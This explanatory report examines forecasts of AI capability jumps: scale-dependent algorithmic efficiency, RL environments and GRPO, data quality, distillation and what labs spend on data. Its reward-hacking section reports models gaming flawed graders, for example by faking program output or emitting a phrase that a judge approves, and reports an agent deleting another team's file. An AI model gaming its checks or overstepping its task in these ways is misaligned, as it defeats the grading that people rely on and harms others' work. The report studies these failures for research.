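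The rate of progress then depends on what a researcher compares new models with. In the paper's first version, Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on ever more compute. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. It is therefore risky to project a historical rate forward without checking which baseline it was measured against.

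### Progress with the scale held fixed

A direct test of this view holds the size of training runs fixed and measures how much methods still improve. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) does this with the first version's numbers. Compute growth and better methods together produced the 21,400-fold gain in efficiency, but at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP the same methods produce only a 155-fold gain. Nearly all of the smaller gain comes from the original switch to the Transformer.

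The NanoGPT speedrun, a hobbyist competition, provides some real data. Contestants race to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every record comes with its code and training curves. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), had AI models estimate how many operations each record run used, and linked the results to the original GPT-2 of 2019. Efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year. Almost all of the speed-up since the contest began in 2024 came from doing fewer operations, rather than from using the hardware more efficiently.

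Spreading the 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP over 2012 to 2023 gives 1.58-fold a year, which almost exactly matches the speedrun estimate. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close, and it doesn't hold for 2019 to 2023, the years that both estimates cover. For that period, the paper's experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold. Speedrun contestants tune their methods to one small task, and some of their tricks probably wouldn't work on larger models. But Gundlach also thinks the paper probably missed some inventions from those years.

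The speedrun's improvements helped models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters about equally, with slightly larger gains for the smaller models. That fits the claim that most refinements have the same value at every scale, but a contest with a fixed model size would tend to miss inventions whose value depends on scale.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of open-weight models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. It fitted this curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. The curve hardly moved on the four of six benchmarks that cover knowledge and general reasoning. It kept rising in mathematics and moved somewhat in instruction following.

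Results on the four stable benchmarks support the compute view, since better methods apparently did little to improve the best models at a given budget. The mathematics results are evidence against it, at least as a complete explanation, because developers were getting better results from the same pretraining compute. The main comparisons are between successive periods, most only three months long, so slow improvement on the other four benchmarks could easily have gone unnoticed.

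### Objections

The most obvious weakness is that the experiments were small. The largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips that were already several generations old. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, found the result suggestive but called the extrapolation heroic, and said that the way algorithmic gains depend on scale might itself change at larger scales.

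In a sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two values of α 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The estimated total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the shares are more trustworthy than the total. The LSTM may also have done badly because nobody knows how to scale one well. Researchers spent years learning to tune large Transformers and have had little reason to do the same for LSTMs.

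The 88% figure would be too low, however, if the efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed 2-fold gain, based on older comparisons. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, reports a mixture-of-experts model that was over 7 times as efficient as its conventional equivalent. Forethought estimates that this gain was found at about 10²² FLOP of compute, and reads this study and a second one as evidence that the advantage grows with compute.

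Data is a bigger omission. The team trained every model on the same web text and left data improvements out of its totals because published estimates are so uncertain. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports experiments, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, that paired training recipes and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Adding a 12-fold gain from data to the team's total would cut the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 68%, unless the benefits of better data also grow with scale. This is only a rough illustration, since the data experiments measured benchmark scores rather than loss.

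It is unclear whether the gains from better data grow with scale. Gundlach regards data as a typical scale-dependent improvement. But the podcast's researchers suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Forethought also cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew.

The paper's analysis also ends before reasoning models appeared, which may be the most serious objection for anyone forecasting the next year or two. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which a theory based on growing compute doesn't easily explain. He thought better data was the more likely cause. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for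 18 months its gains came from post-training and more RL.

That history counts against the claim that pretraining scale drives everything. It counts less against a broader version of the compute view, because OpenAI was increasing its RL compute quickly from a low base. Forethought thinks RL on checkable problems is probably scale-dependent too. Since a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, RL helps a strong model much more than a weak one. But nobody has measured how the gain from RL changes with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer, and Forethought says the evidence is inconclusive.

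Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, raised a different doubt about Josephson's version of the argument. He noted that fewer labs can afford experiments at frontier scale as runs become more expensive, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. He suggested that researchers may be able to spot good ideas in small experiments and extrapolate. Josephson replied that the leading labs' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of top chips, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. Both could be right, but Josephson concedes that a lab can discover an important method without a frontier-size run, even if it needs one to get the full benefit.

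### If compute growth slows

If the compute view is right, measured algorithmic progress will slow when training compute grows more slowly, which wouldn't follow from the usual picture of steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues assume that training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. With the exponent of 0.39, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 2-fold a year, the advantage would grow only 1.3-fold a year, and with flat compute it would stop growing.

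A slowdown in compute growth would therefore slow the growth of effective compute both directly and by reducing efficiency gains. Counting only this source of efficiency, effective compute measured against the LSTM grows about 7-fold a year at the historical pace (4.1 × 1.7), but would grow 2.6-fold at the slower pace. A forecaster who assumed that software would still contribute 1.7-fold a year would expect 3.4-fold growth at that slower pace.

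Whitfill and colleagues make a similar prediction using a different argument. In their model, labs need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so slower growth in compute eventually slows the discovery of those algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The result depends on their assumption that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress. This assumption matters a great deal if AI systems start doing the research.

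If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a government limit on the size of training runs would be more effective than most estimates imply, because the compute needed to build a dangerous model would fall more slowly under the limit. Forethought concludes that plans to restrict research into algorithms while allowing compute to grow would be less effective than those estimates imply. For example, if nobody had discovered the Transformer by now, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so easily at today's scale that somebody would soon notice.

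The same reasoning leaves room for a capability jump. A lab that found another invention like the Transformer today could use it immediately in runs far larger than any that existed in 2017. By the paper's estimate, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was worth about 77-fold in that year. Forethought adds that larger budgets may bring within reach inventions that had no visible benefit before, in which case the past rate of discovery is a poor guide to the future rate, which could be higher or lower. However, Gundlach and colleagues found only two such changes in the years they studied, and one of them corrected an earlier mistake.

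## The view that better reinforcement learning environments will cause a jump

Better environments could raise capability without a new training algorithm or more compute. People who expect them to cause a jump argue that labs have already used a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, but that models learned little from much of it because the environments were too few, too narrow or faulty. With a large supply of good environments, they argue, the same compute would improve models much more. This argument depends on how models learn from an environment, and especially on how often they learn nothing from it.

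### How a model learns from a group of rollouts

GRPO, the algorithm that compares each rollout's score with its group's average, stands for group-relative policy optimisation. The "policy" is simply the model in training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the full formula for the comparison, which also rescales the result:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

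In the earlier bug-fixing example, where two of eight rollouts passed, rescaling turns +0.75 and −0.25 into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The algorithm also limits how far one update can shift any probability and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

Each rollout gets a single score, so an update reinforces the irrelevant steps in a passing rollout along with the useful ones. The method still works because useful steps appear more often in rollouts that pass. Over thousands of groups, the model becomes more likely to take them, while the effects on irrelevant steps roughly cancel out.

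Rare successes have a large effect. If only one rollout in 64 passes, its advantage is +7.9, while each failure gets just −0.13. But the group needs at least one success, because identical scores make every advantage zero. For a task the model solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of passing on one attempt | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
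|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of including at least one success for the model to learn from. At 0.1%, about 94 groups in every 100 contain only failures, and the lab still pays for all 64 attempts. It would need about 1,300 rollouts of the harder task to have the same 73% chance of a success. Tasks that the model almost always solves are just as wasteful.

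Even a useful group conveys little information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contrasts this with pretraining, in which the model can learn from every token. In RL, the model may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a score. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and an average of about 0.14 bits when the pass rate is 2%.

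One remedy is partial credit. Surge AI, a company that sells environments, trained a model on office-style tasks whose graders check several criteria separately. Only 16.8% of the training tasks produced any reward when a rollout had to meet every criterion to score, compared with 82.7% when the score was the fraction of criteria met. However, a model trained with partial credit may learn to collect the easy points and leave the hard part of the job undone.

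### Kinds of environment

Code repositories and mathematics problems came first and remain the most plentiful. A mathematics environment needs little more than a question and an answer to check against. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking, partly because skill at mathematics problems doesn't carry over to other work as well as they would like.

Other environments imitate websites. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The model receives a structured description of the page and responds by clicking or typing, and the grader checks its final answer. Imitations of office software work similarly. A model might have to turn a table of sales into a summary by region, which the grader compares with a reference spreadsheet.

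The growth in reinforcement learning environments is in longer workflows. Barber and Denain describe coding environments that now include an issue tracker and a code editor as well as the repository, so the model works more like an employed programmer. Business tasks such as filing an expense report or updating customer records are another big growth area. One founder expected the field to move towards complete jobs in which the model uses several browser tabs before submitting anything.

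It's easy to build such environments badly. If a button does nothing on a copy of a website, a model trained on the copy learns something false about the real site. A researcher at one lab complained that "everyone" has an AI model write these copies quickly, and that many are so buggy they are useless.

### What makes an environment good

The most basic requirement is a grader that gives high scores only to rollouts that really did the task. Such a grader is hard to build, even for code. DeepSeek used thousands of competition problems whose original tests were not public, so it had a model write new ones. It discarded tests that correct programs failed, then selected tests that caught known wrong programs. But such tests don't distinguish a well-designed program from a clumsy one that happens to work, and a researcher told Barber and Denain that this is a growing problem for coding environments.

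Task difficulty matters because of the arithmetic above. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Others would include some tasks that the model can't do yet, expecting it to solve them as it improves. A task that nobody has solved may be impossible, so one founder has a second person attempt such tasks without seeing the answer. A lab might also drop a task as too easy once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

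Experiments support the preference for problems of medium difficulty. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 easy, medium or hard programming problems. The copy trained on easy problems improved fastest at first, but the copy trained on medium problems eventually did as well or better, and was stronger on harder test questions. Training on hard problems was slow because the model rarely solved them.

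The right difficulty changes as the model improves, which is a problem for any fixed set of tasks. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, built environments that can generate endless problems of adjustable size, such as sums over longer and longer lists. After each step, a controller updates the difficulty:

new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (pass rate − target pass rate)

Here β sets how fast the difficulty changes. If the model passes more often than the target, the problems get harder, and if it passes less often, they get easier. When the difficulty in one environment stops rising, the system swaps that environment for another. Xu and colleagues got worse results when they chose difficulty at random or turned off the swapping.

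Interviewees also said tasks should share skills, so that progress on one helps with the next. The evidence for this is weaker. Sancaktar and colleagues made 1,012 chains of related problems. One chain starts with the angle between two compass bearings, moves on to the smallest sector that contains a list of bearings, and ends with the same calculation for every point in a network. Models trained on these chains solved more of the medium and hard problems in the training set than models trained on unrelated problems of the same difficulty. But they scored only slightly better on outside benchmarks, and not in every version of the experiment.

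Barber and Denain's interviewees considered quality control the main obstacle to producing environments in bulk. One founder said that experts are not that hard to find, but that it is harder to manage a growing number of them and check that they aren't handing in work written by a language model.

### The argument for a jump

The fullest case for a jump comes from Mechanize, a startup that builds RL environments and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (June 2025), its founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil compared RL with language models before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a pretrained model for each task. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could often do a new task when given a few examples, and it frequently beat the specialised models.

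Barnett and colleagues think RL is still at the earlier stage. Labs train models on a small number of environments, and the resulting skills break down outside them. Barnett and colleagues expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to tasks they weren't trained on. This would be a jump because, at some level of variety, the model would start to pick up general habits, such as noticing and recovering from its own mistakes, as well as the skills specific to each environment.

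As an example of the shortage, they estimate that DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. GPT-3's training text would take a person tens of thousands of years to write. R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. An RL run with 1,000 times as much compute, comparable to the pretraining of a frontier model, would need tasks that take a person about 6,000 years, if the lab reused each task as much as DeepSeek did. They round this up to 10,000 years, roughly the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V.

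The 600,000 figure seems to be a mistake. *DeepSeek-R1* lists only about 80,000 reasoning problems for RL, of which 26,000 are mathematics. About 600,000 is the number of worked solutions that DeepSeek later generated for supervised training. The number of training steps suggests a larger RL set, of around 200,000 problems. On the same assumptions, the larger run would therefore need between 800 and 2,000 years of tasks. If anything, this correction strengthens the case for a jump, because a lab would have fewer tasks to build and could finish them sooner.

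Mechanize proposes to supply environments through replication training, in which a model has to reproduce existing software from a detailed specification. The grader checks whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. There is plenty of software to copy, and reproducing a large program could take the equivalent of months of human work. Barnett and colleagues admit that thorough tests still take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely need to make exact copies. They also doubt that the method would teach a model to manage a project or make plans outside software.

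In a second essay, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) explain why poor environments would have held progress back. They treat tasks and compute as complements, so a lab gains little from increasing one without the other. They estimate that a lab would soon spend about $2,400 on compute for each task over the task's lifetime, so it would be foolish to economise on the task itself. The estimate assumes groups of 64 rollouts, a number they attribute to DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek actually used 16, which would lower the estimate to $600, but their argument still holds.

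If tasks and compute are complements, and labs have been short of good tasks, then each additional good task is very valuable. The shortage could also end quickly, since hiring people to write tasks takes less time than building a data centre. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* describes the view that labs increased RL compute while using "very crappy environments", and that performance will rise considerably once they get good ones. It disputes this view on the grounds that labs have been improving their environments all along, so those gains are already part of the trend.

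### DeepSeek-R1 as a demonstration

DeepSeek's January 2025 experiment is still the clearest public example of how much RL can achieve with simple tasks. The company took a pretrained model and applied GRPO to it without first showing it any worked solutions. Each update used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and DeepSeek made 10,400 updates, so the model produced over five million rollouts.

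DeepSeek graded the model's answers with simple rules. In mathematics, the final answer had to match the reference, and in programming, the code had to pass a set of tests. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

The share of problems the model solved on one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students. Its answers also became much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches, which nobody had directly taught it to do. This is an encouraging precedent for people who expect a jump, because the tasks were few, cheap and narrow compared with those Mechanize has in mind.

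The environments were not the only cause of the improvement. After about 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout, and accuracy and response length both rose sharply at that point. The resulting model was awkward to use because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek added supervised examples and a second round of RL that included general requests. Mathematics scores have already risen from 15.6%, so labs can't repeat that large gain there. The question for forecasters is whether new environments can produce a similar gain in other kinds of work.

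### Experiments with more environments

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three practices that researchers loosely call "environment scaling": collecting more attempts in a fixed environment, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new environments with different rules. Mechanize's argument is mainly about new environments, and the experiments suggest this emphasis is right.

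Sancaktar and colleagues found that adding more tasks of the same kind did little to improve a model's performance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 programming problems and then on 81,000, and in both cases performance levelled off early. They then compared two training runs, each using 20,000 artificial problems. In the first, the model always had to write a program that fitted some examples. In the second, it did this for only 5,000 problems, and for the other 15,000 it had to predict a program's output, work out which input had produced an output, or find an input that made a program fail its test.

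The model trained on the mixed set did clearly better in mathematics, even though the set contained only coding problems. In programming, it was slightly less likely to succeed on its first attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation that a model trained on very similar environments may learn their surface patterns instead of a general skill.

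Using many more environments seems to help only modestly. Xu and colleagues trained models on 8, 64, 512 and 2,739 environments with the same training budget, and the models improved at each step, but only gradually. Their larger model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 35.9% on five reasoning benchmarks before RL and 54.3% after training on the full set. RL on a fixed set of 7,500 mathematics problems, without any of the new environments, raised it to 52.0%, nearly nine-tenths of the same improvement.

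The study by Xu and colleagues is an imperfect test of the argument for a jump, because they made all 2,739 environments from programming-contest problems. These environments differ from one another far less than a spreadsheet differs from a customer database. Their models were also much smaller than frontier models, and a small model may lack the capacity to benefit from great variety.

Studies of tool use, in which models call other software, come closer to office work. *EnvFactory* (2026) compared 50, 75 and 85 environments for three small models. More environments helped every time, with a smaller gain from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75. The paper presents this as diminishing returns, but a smaller gain was to be expected because the last step added only 10 environments and the one before it added 25. *EnvScaler* (2026) has better evidence of diminishing returns. The largest improvement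 came from the first 20 environments and progress was slower after that, but the test used supervised training on successful attempts, not RL.

Making environments harder may help more than adding new ones. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly extends existing tasks with steps that depend on earlier ones. Training on these longer tasks raised scores by about 10 percentage points on each of three agent benchmarks, averaged over three models. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that whether adding environments helps depends on how varied they are.

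The best evidence from a large model is *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 announcement of the model of that name. The model's developers say that its post-training gains over the previous generation came mainly from scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". They worked to make the environments harder and more general, and avoided aiming at particular benchmarks.

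The published scores fit that account fairly well. Alibaba rates the pretrained base of Qwen3.5 as about equal to that of its previous flagship, so most of the difference between the finished models probably comes from post-training. The score rose from 18.8 to 38.3 on Tool Decathlon, which tests work with many software tools, and from 33.5 to 46.1 on MCP-Mark, a similar test. Programming results were mixed. The score on Terminal Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 22.5 to 52.5. But the score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 75.3 to 76.4, and the new model did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems.

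The company may have achieved something close to a jump in tool use and some kinds of programming, but its scores on other programming tests hardly changed. That is less than the general leap Mechanize predicted. The evidence is also one developer's explanation of its own product, unsupported by an experiment that changed only the environments.

### Reward hacking

A lab that builds thousands of environments in a hurry will also build thousands of faulty graders. Some mistakes are fairly harmless. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and found that the kind of error matters more than how common it is.

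Random errors mostly slow learning down. In theory, they multiply the learning signal by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers passed) − (share of right answers failed)

A grader that misjudges 40% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.2, so only a fifth of the signal is left. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the questions and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with correct scores. But another model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the scores, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

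Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by deliberately adding a flaw to the grader for arithmetic problems, for which they always knew the right answer. In one version, the grader also passed wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about the 50th update, nearly every rollout passed. The scores in each group were then all the same, so the model stopped learning at a mediocre level of accuracy.

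In another version, the grader passed any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but still did most of the sums properly, and its final accuracy was 64%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% under a sound grader. The model had learned to write something that looked like a Python program and then make up the output. Very few answers contained the word at the start of training, so checking the grader then would have revealed hardly any errors.

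It is hard to increase the supply of environments quickly because a sample of early rollouts may not reveal an important flaw in the grader. In one sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, a program that searched repeatedly for weaknesses found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks. AI judges, which office work and writing often require, can be worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, some have approved an answer containing only a colon, and when researchers trained a model against one such judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned judges for its reasoning tasks, and it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage.

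However, a flaw does no harm if the model never learns to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which programming tests passed some wrong answers. The faulty tests inflated training scores by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate problems was almost the same as with better tests.

How often finished models cheat gives a rough idea of how well labs are coping. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

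The low rates at the top suggest that reward hacking need not stop labs from using far more environments. Barber and Denain's interviewees had also seen models become less prone to it over the previous year, though they still ranked it as a top concern. But Gray Swan tests trained models, and a lab can make those models cheat less by penalising cheating separately. Even if a model rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios, the lab may have used much of the model's RL compute on tasks whose graders rewarded the wrong thing.

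## The view that better data, and spending on it, drives progress

Environments are only part of the training material that labs buy or make. Labs also filter enormous collections of web text, have large models write training text for smaller ones, and pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write questions and worked answers. Some researchers think this work explains most of the efficiency gains that forecasters credit to algorithms. If they are right, a lab could perhaps produce a jump in capability by spending a lot more on data.

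The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues for this view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge thinks forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, because calling everything except compute "algorithmic" hides that data has changed most. He thinks few recent algorithms have made a big difference. The main exception is RL on problems with checkable answers, and he considers even that partly a data advance, since RL began to work only once pretrained models could solve some of the problems.

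Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, which is newer and performs far better, although its architecture and training setup are almost the same. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web pages with little filtering. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger dataset with a great deal of synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child who wandered in from the jungle to sit an exam, and Qwen3 to one whose parents have drilled it for that exam since birth. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but tests don't cover that material.

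A larger dataset takes more compute to train on, so not all of Qwen3's advantage comes from the quality of its data. Training a model on material similar to a test can also raise its test scores more than its ability at other work. Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence, and he saw some signs in 2025 that new algorithms were starting to contribute more.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason to suspect that data matters. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, it rose about a million-fold between them, but their designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Better data and scale-dependent improvements could each explain part of the rest. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, isn't sure that the data explanation works quantitatively, because some studies that try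 to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

### Training old designs on new data

Millidge suggested a direct test: training an old design and a new one on both old and new data, using the same compute each time. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiments were a small version of this test. In them, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain from 2019 to 2025, and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain.

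The podcast's researchers combined seven recipes with seven public datasets. The oldest, OpenWebText, contains only about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web, and its makers trained a separate model to predict which pages would help. The researchers then scored every combination on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

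Better data alone raised efficiency 1.51-fold a year, and better recipes alone raised it 1.24-fold. Using both raised it only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate six-year gains, 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes, would give 44-fold. The podcast calls the two kinds of gain mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but the savings in compute evidently overlap. At this small scale, a lab that already had the 2025 data would have gained only about another 1.25-fold from the 2025 recipe.

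The Pile, one of the newer datasets, did worse than OpenWebText. It includes patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and code. The likely reason is that the test questions resemble ordinary English web pages, so the extra variety didn't help. "Better" data therefore partly means data that suits the test, which is close to what Millidge meant.

Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages. Better selection can't keep producing gains indefinitely, because the archive has a limited number of good pages. The experiment did not cover synthetic data or material from paid experts, which are the kinds of data a lab could still expand. The podcast's researchers had no particular reason to think synthetic data would fall short, but they noted that progress in pretraining would stall if it did.

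### Distillation

Distillation is the clearest way for data to reduce the compute that a model needs. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the word that actually came next in a text. In classic distillation, a small "student" model also learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to the other words. If a text continues "she poured the tea into a" with "cup", the teacher might give 70% to "cup", 15% to "mug" and almost nothing to "bicycle". The student then learns from this one sentence that "mug" would also have made sense, which it would otherwise need many more sentences to learn. Labs now often use a simpler form, in which the student trains on text that the teacher has generated, such as worked solutions to problems.

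DistilBERT, from 2019, is an early example. Its teacher was BERT, a Google language model that learned to fill in missing words. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much compute. That is nominally a 33-fold gain in training efficiency (1 / 0.03).

Including BERT's own training, however, brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, for a student slightly worse than its teacher. Anyone who already has the teacher still saves compute, and does so again with each new student. The smaller model also needs less compute to run.

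Estimates of software progress usually leave out the teacher's compute too, so they can exaggerate efficiency gains, especially in catch-up progress.

Although distillation does little to extend the frontier, other synthetic data may help the best models. A lab can let a model reason for a long time about a problem, keep the attempts that reach the right answer, and train the next model to reach it with less reasoning. The extra ability comes from the compute used for the long reasoning, so the lab doesn't need a larger teacher model. The method works best where a program can check the answers.

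### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, tries to sort all these gains into five kinds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Better optimisers, mixture of experts | Under 10× since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself |
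| Handling long inputs | Network designs that need less memory | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Tuning to particular hardware | Faster low-level code | Perhaps 3× to 20× for one setup, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert answers, distillation, filtering | Important, but he has no overall figure |
| New kinds of training and use | RL, images, tools | Can't be expressed as efficiency |

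Hardware tuning has a ceiling because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. Labs keep tuning because each new generation of chips requires it again, but the gains don't accumulate from year to year.

Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a small open-source model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. That is roughly a 600-fold fall in cost, which Byrnes splits like this:

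6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning) × 8 (data) = 600

If software progress means using less training compute, cheaper hardware and hardware tuning don't count, because they don't reduce the number of operations. The other two factors give a 40-fold gain, and data accounts for about 56% of it on a logarithmic scale. The podcast's separate figures for data and recipes imply about 66%. The agreement is limited evidence, because Byrnes chose his factors to fit the total and says he didn't check them in detail. His numbers show that the data explanation could work, but they don't measure how much data contributed.

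Byrnes also suspects that better data improves benchmark scores and practical usefulness more than it improves a model's ability to predict ordinary text. If so, better data can't explain much of the 3-fold yearly gain in the 2024 pretraining study, which measured only text prediction. It would better explain the higher rates that Ho and colleagues found using benchmarks. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the price of using a model at a given level of quality has fallen about 3-fold a year. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that learn from them, which can then do work that used to require a large model.

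### What labs have paid

Barber and Denain recount that the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. This is the best-known figure for data spending, but it refers to spending under discussion, not to a payment or contract.

Suppliers' revenue is better evidence of what labs pay. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models. These figures are from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report on a Mercor financial document. By June, Mercor's annualized revenue was $2 billion, about twice the January rate, and the company expected it to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026.

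Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, or roughly $410 million of the $614 million. The gross figure is the right measure of customer spending, but it makes Mercor's own business look much larger than it is. At $100 an hour, $410 million would pay for about 4 million hours of work, or about 2,000 people working full time for a year.

Handshake, which began as a job site for university graduates, has grown even faster. The Information put its gross revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January 2026. Like Mercor's $2 billion, this figure is annualised from a short period, so a few bad months would make the real total much lower. Millidge put the revenue of Surge AI and Scale AI, two older suppliers, at about $1 billion each in 2025. Neither Surge nor Snorkel AI, a smaller competitor, seems to have published its 2026 revenue.

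Some of the largest sums in the industry are investments in data companies rather than spending on data. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, in a deal that also brought Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The valuation reflects what investors expect labs and other companies to spend in future.

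EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate comes from two entrepreneurs who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for reinforcement learning environments.

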